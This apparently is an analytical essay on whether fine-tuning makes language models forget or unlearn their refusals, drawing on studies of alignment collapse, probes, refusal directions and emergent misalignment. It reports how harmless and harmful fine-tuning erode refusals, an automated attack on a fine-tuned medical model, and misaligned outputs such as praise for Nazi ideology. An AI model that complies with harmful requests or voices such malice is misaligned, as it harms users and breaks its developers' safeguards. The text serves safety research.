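The formula describes one step, but a long run can have side effects that can't be predicted from its first step. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning may at first avoid the weights' safety-relevant directions and later start moving along them. They want to explain why harmless fine-tuning regularly damages refusals, even though safety behavior seems to depend on relatively few directions, which a random update would almost entirely miss.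 In a model with a billion weights and 100 such directions, about one ten-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie along them.

Their explanation is curvature. Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning error at the start, and H for the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + ½t²·Hg

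The first term can avoid the sensitive directions. The second bends the path, and it can point into those directions even if g does not. Movement along them then grows as t². Damage grows as the square of this movement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If g had pointed along the sensitive directions from the start, doubling the time would multiply the damage by only four. The theory would explain why refusals can look safe early in training and then collapse, and why blocking the sensitive directions identified at the start may not protect refusals for long.

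The evidence is stronger for the starting point than for the mechanism. Springer and colleagues confirmed in two small chat models that safety-relevant sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. For these models they used an overlap score instead of computing Hg, which would have required too much computation. The score measures how much of the total change in the weights lies along the sensitive directions. A high score shows where the weights ended up, but it would be the same if the updates had pointed along those directions from the first step.

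The score generally distinguished more damaging datasets from less damaging ones when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, but not reliably with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Not all fine-tuning caused damage. After LoRA training on two of the three harmless datasets, the larger model scored 1.10 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before. The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. It leaves an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the law needs a further assumption.

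Guo and colleagues found some independent evidence that the geometry shifts during training. In their models, harmless fine-tuning concentrated safety-related sensitivity in late parts of the network. Treating the sensitive directions as fixed is therefore risky, though their experiments did not test whether curvature steers updates into those directions.

Even if curvature steers the updates, the resulting loss of refusals is not passive in the strict sense. The curvature is that of the error on the new data, so those data still drive the weight changes throughout fine-tuning.

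### A fast loss from the signal and a slow one from noise

The best evidence that cases really divide by cause comes from models that lost the same rules first from their output and much later from their representations. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar whose rules they knew in full. Each sequence starts from one symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, other rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols. The model is given only these 16. The main experiment uses 24 kinds of symbol, each of which can become any of six pairs that are interchangeable, like synonyms.

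After a million training steps, the models had learned the grammar. Luo and colleagues then deleted half of the rules at every level and fine-tuned the models for up to ten million steps on sequences generated from the remaining rules. The fine-tuning introduced no new rules and no explicit penalty for using the deleted ones.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a model still wrote with the deleted rules by having it generate sequences and counting how often those rules appeared. They tested whether it still understood the rules by replacing part of a sequence with a deleted synonym and comparing the model's internal activity before and after. If the model treats the two versions as synonyms, its representations of them are nearly identical. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature from a model's internal activity, to identify hidden symbols in sequences that used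 only the remaining rules, then tested it on sequences that used deleted ones.

The share of deleted rules in the output quickly fell from half to nearly zero, but the representations barely changed until the models had trained for orders of magnitude more steps. In the meantime, the models rarely produced the deleted rules but could still process them in the input. When Luo and colleagues gave them the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, they usually completed it correctly with the remaining ones. Much later, they began to write second halves that didn't fit, almost always after first halves that contained deleted rules.

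Luo and colleagues attribute the fast loss to the training signal. In a simplified model with fixed representations, the first step moves the logits in proportion to the difference between the new data's probabilities and the old data's, which is the average of −G. The difference is smaller for rules at higher levels of the grammar, so these should disappear later. With three rules left per symbol, the predicted delay at the top level is about five times that at the bottom, and the measured curves were consistent with this. However, the theory is incomplete. A linear approximation of the network, which holds K fixed, reproduced the timing only at the bottom level and was too slow at the others. This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on a fixed kernel.

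They attribute the slow loss to noise. Each training step uses a random batch of 128 sequences, whose gradient differs a little from the average over all possible sequences. Once a model has adapted to the smaller grammar, the average gradient is small, and these random differences cause most of the change in its weights.

The learning rate, η, should affect the two kinds of loss differently. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common optimizer that changes each weight by roughly η per step. If the updates to a weight keep the same sign, t steps move it by about ηt. If their signs are random, most of the movement cancels and t steps move it by only about η√t. With η at 0.0001, moving a weight by 0.01 takes 100 steps under a steady signal and 10,000 under noise. Tripling η cuts these numbers to about 33 and 1,100. A loss due to a steady signal should therefore depend on η × steps, and a loss due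 to noise on η² × steps. Luo and colleagues trained at three learning rates across a tenfold range, and both predictions held.

They then altered the suspected causes separately.

| Change to the fine-tuning | Deleted rules in the output | Representations of deleted rules |
|---|---|---|
| No further push against very unlikely symbols | Level off at a small share | Lost on the same schedule |
| Weight decay | Disappear on the same schedule | Lost sooner, if the decay is fast enough |
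| Pull toward the weights before fine-tuning | Disappear on the same schedule | Lost later, or kept throughout |

Luo and colleagues tested whether a model ruins its representations by suppressing the deleted rules ever more strongly. They dropped a wrong symbol from the error once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one. After the fast loss, this should leave an average gradient near zero, with only the noise still at work. The representations deteriorated along the same curve as before. Together with the learning-rate result, this is good evidence that noise is the cause, although the test removes only one source of steady pressure and others may remain.

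Weight decay is the clearest case of forgetting on this view, because it doesn't depend on the training examples. It multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. It takes full effect over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps if η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. When this was shorter than the time it took noise to erase the representations, they disappeared in about the time decay takes, but when it was longer, noise did most of the damage first.

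The pull toward the old weights had the opposite effect. When it was strong enough, the probe stayed almost perfectly accurate for the whole run, but the deleted rules still disappeared from the output. Elastic weight consolidation also pulls weights toward their old values. It may have protected refusals so poorly in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues partly because a model can change its behavior without moving its weights very far.

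### Relearning, natural language and refusals

Luo and colleagues also measured how quickly their models could recover, by retraining them on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning and counting the steps until the deleted rules made up 45% of the output again. If retraining began between the fast and the slow loss, the models relearned the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. If it began after the representations were gone, they relearned only the top level faster than a new network, and the other three more slowly. The bottom level was always slower to relearn, because a new network learns it within a few steps, whereas a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. Relearning slowed even before the representations began to deteriorate, because further fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less likely. These results come from a single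 run.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in natural language. They trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100. Its grasp of French began to fail only after about step 100, when its representations of real French sentences grew more similar to those of the same sentences with their words shuffled. At step 100, the model could recover its French almost immediately with further training. From step 1,000 onward, it needed nearly as much training as a model trained only on English. The pattern also held for French-only fine-tuning, for English and Turkish, and without weight decay.

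Step 100 is very early in a run of 100,000 steps, so the slow loss may not be slow in practice. Luo and colleagues tested the noise explanation only in the grammar, and the later decline in French could have another cause. When they fine-tuned two larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to format code in one style, they found the two-stage pattern only in some cases. They did not study reinforcement learning.

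Most of their experiments also removed rules without replacing them. A smaller set replaced the rules at one level of the grammar with new ones, which is closer to teaching a contrary rule. The models' predictions first worsened to about the accuracy possible from the levels below the changed one, and the models learned the new rules only much later. It looks as if the models lost the old rules before learning the new ones, but the measurements tracked the new rules, so they cannot show whether the old representations were gone.

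None of this work involved refusals, but it narrows down what could cause their loss. Noise and weight decay are strictly passive. The noise comes from the choice of examples in each batch, but it favors no answer over another. Both act slowly on representations, whereas refusals collapse after brief fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also conclude that harmless fine-tuning does not destroy the internal representation of safety. That resembles the early stage in the grammar models, when the training signal suppresses a behavior that the network could still support.

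Harmless fine-tuning only partly resembles the grammar experiments. Fitting the smaller grammar required the models to stop using the deleted rules, because a remaining rule appeared wherever a deleted one might have been used. But a model can fit harmless examples and still refuse harmful prompts. The loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to be caused by the training signal but not required by it. The main grammar experiments do not include such a case.

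Researchers could check the first half of this by repeating harmless fine-tuning at several learning rates (η). If refusals disappeared on a schedule set by η × steps, that would suggest that the signal removed them, rather than noise. Researchers still couldn't tell whether the model forgot or unlearned the refusals, because required changes, side effects through K and the bending that Springer and colleagues describe should all follow that schedule.

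## The view that what survives inside the model decides

According to the third view, whether a model has really forgotten a rule depends on whether the rule's internal basis survives, regardless of how the model lost its refusals. If the basis survives, the rule is only outweighed. Applying this test requires looking inside the network and identifying which part of it is the rule, which looks easy in a model with two weights.

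### Three models with the same answer

Suppose a model decides whether to refuse by computing a score:

score = w_s · (is a request) + w_h · (is harmful)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't, and the model refuses when the score is positive. A chat model with weights (−2, 4) scores −2 on a harmless request, so it complies. On a harmful request it scores −2 + 4 = 2 and refuses. Further training could turn it into any of three other models.

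| Model | w_s, w_h | Score on a harmless request | Score on a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | −2, 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Outweighed rule | −6, 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Erased rule | −2, 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Contrary rule | 1, −3 | 1 | −2 |

All three altered models comply with harmful requests by the same margin, but their weights differ. Harmfulness still adds 4 to the score in the outweighed model, adds nothing in the erased model, and subtracts 3 in the contrary model.

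But the score can also use the features "harmless request" and "harmful request" instead of "is a request" and "is harmful", since every request is either harmless or harmful. The weight on "harmless request" is then w_s, and the weight on "harmful request" is w_s + w_h. The chat model becomes (−2, 2), and the altered models become (−6, −2), (−2, −2) and (1, −2). Every score stays the same, but the weight on "harmful request" has gone from 2 in the chat model to −2 in all three altered models, so each of them now looks like a contrary rule.

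Both pairs of numbers describe the same model, but it matters which pair the network stores, because gradient steps adjust the stored numbers. Suppose a developer trains the chat model only on harmless requests, rewarding it for complying. "Is harmful" is 0 for a harmless request, so the gradient changes only w_s. If training lowers w_s from −2 to −6, the score on harmful requests falls from 2 to −2, although training included none. This is the outweighed model. A network that stored the other pair would lower its weight on "harmless request" from −2 to −6, leave its weight on "harmful request" at 2, and continue to refuse harmful requests.

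The kernel K measures this difference. For a model this simple, K is the dot product of two inputs' features. For a harmless and a harmful request, K is (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1 in the first description and (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0 in the second. Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in real chat models, so in this respect they resemble the first network more than the second. That is some reason to prefer the first description, under which the three models differ.

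### Old facts that come back on their own

The clearest evidence that a network can lose a behavior but keep what underlies it comes from work on facts. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on invented biographies of 4,000 people, with details such as birthplace and employer. They randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. After the models had learned all these facts, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned them on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

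Recall of A's facts collapsed before the models had learned much about the new people. It partly recovered as training continued, then slowly declined. In one model, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% and eventually fell to 75%. The fine-tuning data covered only the new people, so the facts about A that came back must have survived the collapse. In a model with a simpler architecture, recall fell as low as 12%. Even then, for 86% of A's facts, the model ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half, so any answer ranked above it came from the other half.

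Palit and colleagues explain this with a small memory in which each fact i has a key

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

The vector μ is common to all facts, much as all questions about birthplaces share their wording. The vector e_i belongs to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A weight matrix W turns the key into a hidden state, h_i = Wk_i, and a later layer reads the answer from it. Let δ_b be the gradient of the error on a new fact b with respect to its hidden state. A gradient step on that fact changes W in proportion to −δ_b k_bᵀ, which moves the hidden state of an old fact a in proportion to −(k_bᵀk_a)δ_b. In a space with many dimensions, the individual parts of two keys are nearly at right angles, so k_bᵀk_a is close to α. Averaging over the new facts gives

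dh_a/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the δ_b. Nothing on the right depends on the old fact a, so all the old hidden states move together. Since all the new answers lie in one half, the common shift favors that half. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the wrong half now wins. Lowering w_s in the two-weight model has the same effect, because it moves every score and leaves the contribution of harmfulness alone.

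The recovery depends on normalization, a step in which the network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that length and leaves less room for what is specific to each fact. Early in fine-tuning this helps with the new facts too, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. After the model has learned them, the shift gets in the way. In Palit and colleagues' derivation, a shift of size s grows when the following quantity is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

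σ · γ_shared − s · γ_specific

Here σ is the length of the fact-specific part, and each γ measures how far that component favors the right answers to the new facts. Once the model's predictions have moved to the right half, γ_shared is close to zero. As the model learns the individual facts, γ_specific turns from negative to positive, and the shift retracts for both old and new facts. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalization from the small memory, the model never recovered the old facts. The timing also fits, because the low point always came when the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts, even though different learning rates and batch sizes moved it from step 34 to step 100.

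The slow decline, by contrast, happens because each old fact also drifts in its own way, and nothing reverses that drift. Blocking the common shift throughout training prevented the collapse in the small memory but did not improve final recall (45%, against 51% without the block). Replaying 16 of 128 old facts also helped mainly during the collapse, raising recall of the others from 17% to 50% at the low point but only from 54% to 62% at the end. If refusals work the same way, the near-complete success of replay in Alssum and colleagues' experiments suggests a shared shift more than erasure.

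Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model with a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts, of which the model recalled 87% before fine-tuning and 28% after 80 steps of fine-tuning on invented people. They took the total change in each weight matrix and removed the single direction that accounted for the largest share of it, typically about 15% of the change by squared size. Recall rose to 77%, whereas removing a random direction of equal size left it at 28%. The edit also made the model forget some of the new facts, but it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. In a second run, with new facts about real products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts while knowing 34% of the new ones. The unedited model had recalled 73% of the old facts when it knew that many new ones.

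The edit is weaker evidence than the spontaneous recovery. Finding the direction requires the original weights, and subtracting the whole change would trivially restore every old fact. The result is still informative because Palit and colleagues had to remove so little.

In the run on real products, the old facts did not return without the edit. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. A general push toward compliance would likewise help with nearly every example in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, so refusals probably would not return on their own, even if their basis is intact.

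### Harm that a model detects and doesn't refuse

For refusals, the usual evidence comes from probes. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with about 97% to 98% of the requests in a harmful-code test. The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activity, before and after fine-tuning, to distinguish 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the late layers of all three fine-tuned models, the AUC was above 0.97, and the curves before and after fine-tuning were nearly the same.

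Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, reached a similar conclusion about harmless fine-tuning. Working mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they computed two directions from average differences in the model's internal activity, one between harmless and harmful prompts and the other between compliant and refusing answers. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the model's activity on harmful prompts moved considerably along the compliance direction and only slightly along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separate in two-dimensional plots. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model can still recognize harm and has become more compliant in general. In the two-weight model, this is the change from (−2, 4) to (−6, 4).

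The plots support the first half of this conclusion better than the projections do. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the small movement along the harmfulness direction whether the model now mistakes harmful prompts for harmless ones. The second half nearly restates the behavior, since almost any model that complies more would probably move along a direction defined by compliant answers, whatever had happened to its rule.

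They also found that the two directions are nearly at right angles in the middle layers, and inferred that detecting harm and deciding to comply are independent processes. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri point to earlier work that counts against this inference, in which directions at right angles could still affect each other when researchers intervened on them.

### What probes leave open

The two-weight model shows that a successful probe proves little. A probe could read the input "is harmful" perfectly in the outweighed, erased and contrary models, because they differ only in the weight that connects this feature to the score, which the probe doesn't measure. A contrary rule even needs the feature, since a model can't comply in response to harmfulness unless it detects harmfulness.

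Tian and colleagues make much the same point about their own result. They trained a new probe for each version of each model, so a high AUC shows that some direction separates the two kinds of request, but not that this direction used to produce refusals. A language model could well distinguish requests for poison from requests for soup without any safety training, from having read about both. A useful control would be to probe a base model that never learned to refuse. If harmfulness were equally readable there, its survival in a fine-tuned model would not be evidence either way about whether the rule survived.

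Other research on probes gives similar warnings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a network can carry leftover information that its later layers never use. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites older experiments in which probes were highly accurate at detecting properties that the models did not need for their tasks. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a powerful probe may learn the classification itself instead of revealing structure already present. That worry is smaller here because Tian and colleagues used simple linear probes. But they trained and tested the probes on requests from the same collection, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious inputs fail to generalize.

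Some experiments have distinguished what a probe can read from a model's activity from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks this activity into many small features and ranks them twice, by their weight in a probe and by their influence on the output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, activity at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although probes could hardly read the count from it. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the same positions, but the activity there no longer influenced the answer.

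A probe that fails is therefore not proof of erasure, just as one that succeeds is not proof of survival.

### Checking the old direction

A stricter test examines what happened to the direction that mattered before fine-tuning. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri distinguish two forms of this test. An anchored analysis measures how strongly harmful prompts still activate the original refusal directions. A comparative analysis extracts the directions again after fine-tuning and measures how far they have moved. Fresh probes make neither measurement, which largely explains how *DataShield* can report intact recognition of harm while *RefusalGuard* reports damage to the refusal mechanism. The training data also differed, with Asif and Mohammadi Amiri using ten harmful examples.

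Tian and colleagues found both survival and damage in the same experiments. Newly trained probes worked almost perfectly, but the harmfulness direction had turned by 54.4° on average across five models, and by 72° in one of them. Because the cosine of 54.4° is 0.58, a later layer that still read along the old direction would pick up only about 58% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, assuming the difference had kept its size. At 72° it would pick up 31%. They also report that between 44% and 55% of the neurons they had linked to harmfulness became less active. This is weak evidence of damage, because about half would do so if each neuron were equally likely to become more or less active.

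Ordinary fine-tuning moves the refusal direction too. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, extracted it repeatedly while training three models on reasoning problems and general dialogue. It drifted throughout, fastest in the first pass through the data. They then added a penalty for changes in the model's activity along the original direction. A mild penalty reduced the drift and preserved more refusals without hurting performance on the new tasks, which suggests the drift is one cause of the loss of refusals. A strong penalty preserved still more refusals, but the model learned less of the new tasks. Since the penalty restrains learning in general, part of its benefit may be unrelated to the direction.

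Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, approached the question from the other side and tried to repair the rule. They took the refusal direction r from the original chat model and edited a layer of the fine-tuned model so that its output h became

h_new = h + α · (rᵀΠh) · r

The matrix Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit amplifies whatever part of the fine-tuned model's output still lies along the old direction. If no part did, rᵀΠh would be zero and the edit would change nothing.

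The edit cut compliance with harmful finance requests from 72% to 7% in a version of Gemma 2 that others had fine-tuned on financial text. In a finance version of Llama 2, compliance fell only from 8.5% to 7%. Across five models, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, so the edit did not simply make them refuse everything. The later layers of these models could evidently still turn the old signal into a refusal.

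Chhabra and colleagues found that harmful prompts produced about a quarter less output along the refusal direction in a medical version of Llama 2 than in the original model. Almost none of the loss came from the edited layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have been passing less of the signal to it. This is partial erasure, and it happened before the signal reached a layer that still worked. But the medical model still refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests in a general test, although it complied with 29% of harmful medical requests. In the two-weight model, losing a quarter of w_h would lower the score on harmful requests from 2 to 1, which is still a refusal. The measurement, like the test, used general requests, so it doesn't show what happens inside the model on requests it no longer refuses.

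In the same medical model, an automated attack succeeded on 31% of attempts before any repair. Strengthening a new direction extracted from the fine-tuned model lowered this to 25%, while strengthening the original direction in the same layer lowered it to 4%. The direction that best describes a model's current activity may therefore be a poor guide to its refusal mechanism.

Even the old direction may not be a fixed reference point. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that internal representations can change meaning between stages of training, and lists this as an open problem in interpretability. If harmful prompts stop activating the old direction, fine-tuning may have removed the rule, or the model may now represent it along a different direction.

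### Which description is the right one?

All of these tests depend on a description of the network in which "the rule" is one of the parts. The two-weight model had two such descriptions, and they led to different conclusions. Anyone who holds this view needs a reason to trust one description over the other.

How the network learns is a good candidate for choosing between the two descriptions, since only one of them correctly predicted what harmless training would do. But this criterion doesn't settle which axes to use. If we turn the axes of the first description by 45°, the features become (s + h)/√2 and (h − s)/√2, where s stands for "is a request" and h for "is harmful". The turn preserves every dot product between inputs, so K is unchanged and a network that stored the new weights would learn exactly as before. The weights are now about (1.4, 4.2) for the chat model, (−1.4, 7.1) for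 the outweighed model, (−1.4, 1.4) for the erased model and (−1.4, −2.8) for the contrary model. The erased model no longer has a zero weight, and the first weight in the other three models has the opposite sign from the chat model's.

Architecture might narrow the choice further. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes the frequent success of simple linear probes to constraints in how language models are built. That would be a reason to describe a network in terms of directions. It wouldn't determine which directions to use, and all three descriptions of the two-weight model are linear.

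*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two conditions that philosophers have proposed: an internal state must carry information about something, and the system must be able to exploit that information. The erased model meets both, because the feature "is harmful" is available to it, even though it gives that feature no weight. Its rule counts as erased only if we also require the model to actually use the information, and this again raises the question of which parts of the model use it.

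The view would be stronger if safety had its own part of the model, because one could then check whether that part was intact. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training and picked out the directions that had changed most. Harmful fine-tuning did not move the weights along these directions any more than training on mathematics did. When the researchers kept only the part of an update that lay along these directions, mathematics training improved the model more than an equally large update along random directions, and harmful training made it more harmful. When they removed these directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, both harmfulness and mathematical skill fell. Any training seems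 to be effective along these directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions inside the models. This is compatible with the probe's AUC of 0.97, because the two sets of activations can spread across the same region and still fall on opposite sides of a boundary through it. A probe needs only that boundary, whereas a compartment would require separate regions. Chhabra and colleagues' successful repair likewise shows that one carefully chosen direction can control refusals fairly selectively, even if the broader set of directions around it also serves other purposes. "The basis of the rule" is therefore a matter of degree, since much of what supports refusals also supports useful behavior and would remain if the rule were lost.

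Causal experiments are the usual way to choose between descriptions, but they may not pick out just one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies strict causal tests to small trained networks and finds many different circuits that pass perfectly. Each circuit also has several valid interpretations, so neither the location of an algorithm nor the algorithm itself is unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract, and that a proposed explanation's faithfulness to a network is well defined. Even if they are right, two explanations could be equally faithful, and one might describe a rule as erased where the other describes it as outweighed.

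A defender of the view can adopt a weaker version that doesn't require a unique description. On this version, a rule counts as outweighed if some small change that contains no instructions about the rule brings it back. A's facts passed this test when they returned during training on other people. Refusals have come close to passing. One repair amplifies a signal the model still produces, but it has to take the direction from the original model. The verdict therefore depends on how small the change must be and how much it may use from the original model, and these limits are the researcher's choices, not facts about the network.

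Changing the axes, however, doesn't change any of the scores. On a harmless request, the outweighed model scores −6, the erased model −2 and the contrary model 1. A tester could identify the contrary model without looking inside it, by making a harmless request and getting a refusal.

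## The view that behavior in untrained situations decides

The fourth view uses this kind of test to define the difference between forgetting and learning. Whether a model has forgotten its rule about harmful requests or learned a contrary one depends on what it does in situations the fine-tuning never covered. The cause of the change and the way the network stores it matter only if they affect what the model would do.

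### Three models that differ only off the test

The two-weight models refuse when their score is positive. The last column below gives their scores for harmful content that comes without a request, such as a threatening letter the user pastes in.

| Model | Harmful request | Harmless request | Harmful content, no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Outweighed rule | −2 | −6 | 4 |
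| Erased rule | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Contrary rule | −2 | 1 | −3 |

A harmless request identifies only the contrary model. The letter distinguishes the outweighed model from the erased one, because only the outweighed model still refuses to engage with it.

The job is harder with a language model than in this example. In a model this simple, the score for the letter always equals the score for a harmful request minus the score for a harmless one (for the outweighed model, −2 − (−6) = 4), so one extra answer is enough to work out the rest. A language model has billions of weights and no such constraint, so its answer to one untrained prompt may be a poor guide to its answer to another.

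### Lost and masked dispositions

Philosophers have a similar problem with dispositions, which are tendencies such as fragility that an object can have without ever showing them. On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, in which packing material protects a fragile glass. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it still seems just as fragile. Johnston calls the packing a mask, and Bird calls it an antidote. Tempering the glass, by contrast, would remove the fragility itself.

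One failure to refuse doesn't prove that the disposition to refuse is gone. The tester should try again without whatever might be masking it. The letter removes the mask for the outweighed model, because that model's strong push toward compliance acts only on requests.

But packing is outside the glass, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's own weights. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that this difference matters. They describe Joon, who is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to milky drinks to avoid discomfort. The enzyme only masks Joon's intolerance. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant but has a natural mask. Handfield and Bird conclude that an object with a lasting mask inside it doesn't have the disposition at all. They allow an exception for temporary masks, such as a glass of milk that,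 for an hour, stops lemons from causing a stomach ache.

If they are right, the outweighed model has lost its disposition to refuse harmful requests but keeps a narrower one, to refuse harmful content that comes without a request. But other philosophers think an object can have a disposition and a lasting internal mask at the same time.

The answer also depends on what counts as the object. In Handfield and Bird's example, a pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the pile together with its control rods and safety mechanism is not. LoRA fine-tuning stores its changes in separate, added weights, so one could similarly say that the original network is still disposed to refuse, but the network together with the added weights is not.

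For a network, the dispute over whether a refusal is masked or lost is largely about words. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute its output for any prompt, whereas nobody can strike the same glass under every possible condition. People could agree on all of those outputs and still disagree about whether the refusal is masked or lost.

The disagreement would be more than verbal in one case, where two networks give identical outputs to every prompt, but one has no rule about harm and the other has the old rule plus a second component that exactly cancels it. On the third view, the second network still has the rule but it is outweighed, whereas on the fourth, both networks have lost it. Further training might make their outputs differ, but that would show how the networks behave after they have been changed.

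### Many rules fit the same answers

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains a more general argument about rules and behavior, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains with an addition problem. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that the person has always meant "quus" by "plus". Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the right answer would be 5. The suggestion is absurd, but it fits every sum the person did earlier.

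The same problem applies to refusal tests. A model that complies with 500 harmful requests may have no rule, an outweighed rule or a contrary rule. It may even have a bizarre rule to comply with exactly these 500 requests and refuse all others. Compliance on the test prompts can't show which of these is true, however many prompts there are.

One reply is to ask what the person *would* have said about larger numbers. Kripke rejected this reply, partly because people have no disposition to add numbers too long to take in. His objection hardly applies to a language model, which accepts text only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and the weights fix the model's response to each of them. But a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten words, so a tester still has to choose a sample.

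Another of Kripke's objections does apply to models. In Handfield and Bird's version, someone adds 189 and 277 and answers 456 instead of 466. This is a mistake if the person was following the rule for addition, but it is correct under some different rule, and the disposition to say 456 doesn't settle which rule it was. Similarly, a model that refuses 95 kinds of harmful request out of 100 could be following "refuse harmful requests" with five errors or "refuse these 95" with none, and even a complete list of its outputs wouldn't settle which.

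Handfield and Bird discuss a possible solution, using the example of a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. We could say that its processor follows the rule for addition and that the display and memory merely interfere. But then we need a reason to choose the processor instead of, say, the processor and memory together, which would have a different disposition. They call this the privileging problem. We met much the same problem with the third view, which requires us to identify which part of a network is the rule.

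David Lewis suggested that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, which has an extra clause. A preference for simple rules would eliminate the bizarre rule about 500 requests. It wouldn't help choose between "harm no longer matters" and "comply because the request is harmful", since both are simple. But these two rules predict different answers to harmless requests, which a tester can check. The fourth view works best when there are only a few simple candidate rules and a prompt for which they predict different answers.

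### Two kinds of bad training that spread differently

Emergent misalignment shows that a model's behavior in situations it wasn't trained on can distinguish two ways of losing good behavior. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments, first reported in 2025, and adds new ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The prompts never mentioned security, and every answer was code with a security hole and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of the same kind.

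The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers excluded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion to hire a killer, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same kind of training.

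Betley and colleagues also trained three groups of comparison models. One group learned from secure code, and another from the same insecure code but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. The third learned to comply with harmful requests. None became misaligned in a similar way.

Models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests, although they gave malicious answers to innocent questions. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but didn't show the same broad malice. The 2026 article describes this difference in refusals but gives no rates.

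Later measurements support the first half of the contrast. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. On average, misaligned behavior increased in all eight models, though only negligibly in one. Their refusal rates, averaged over the datasets, changed by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points, and three models refused slightly more than before. Larger changes in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, but there was clearly no large general drop in refusals.

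Each kind of training damaged something that the other left mostly intact. If good behavior were a single quantity that bad training reduces, the two should have had similar effects. Testing with only harmful requests would have missed most of the damage from training on insecure code, and testing with only the eight questions would have missed the loss of refusals.

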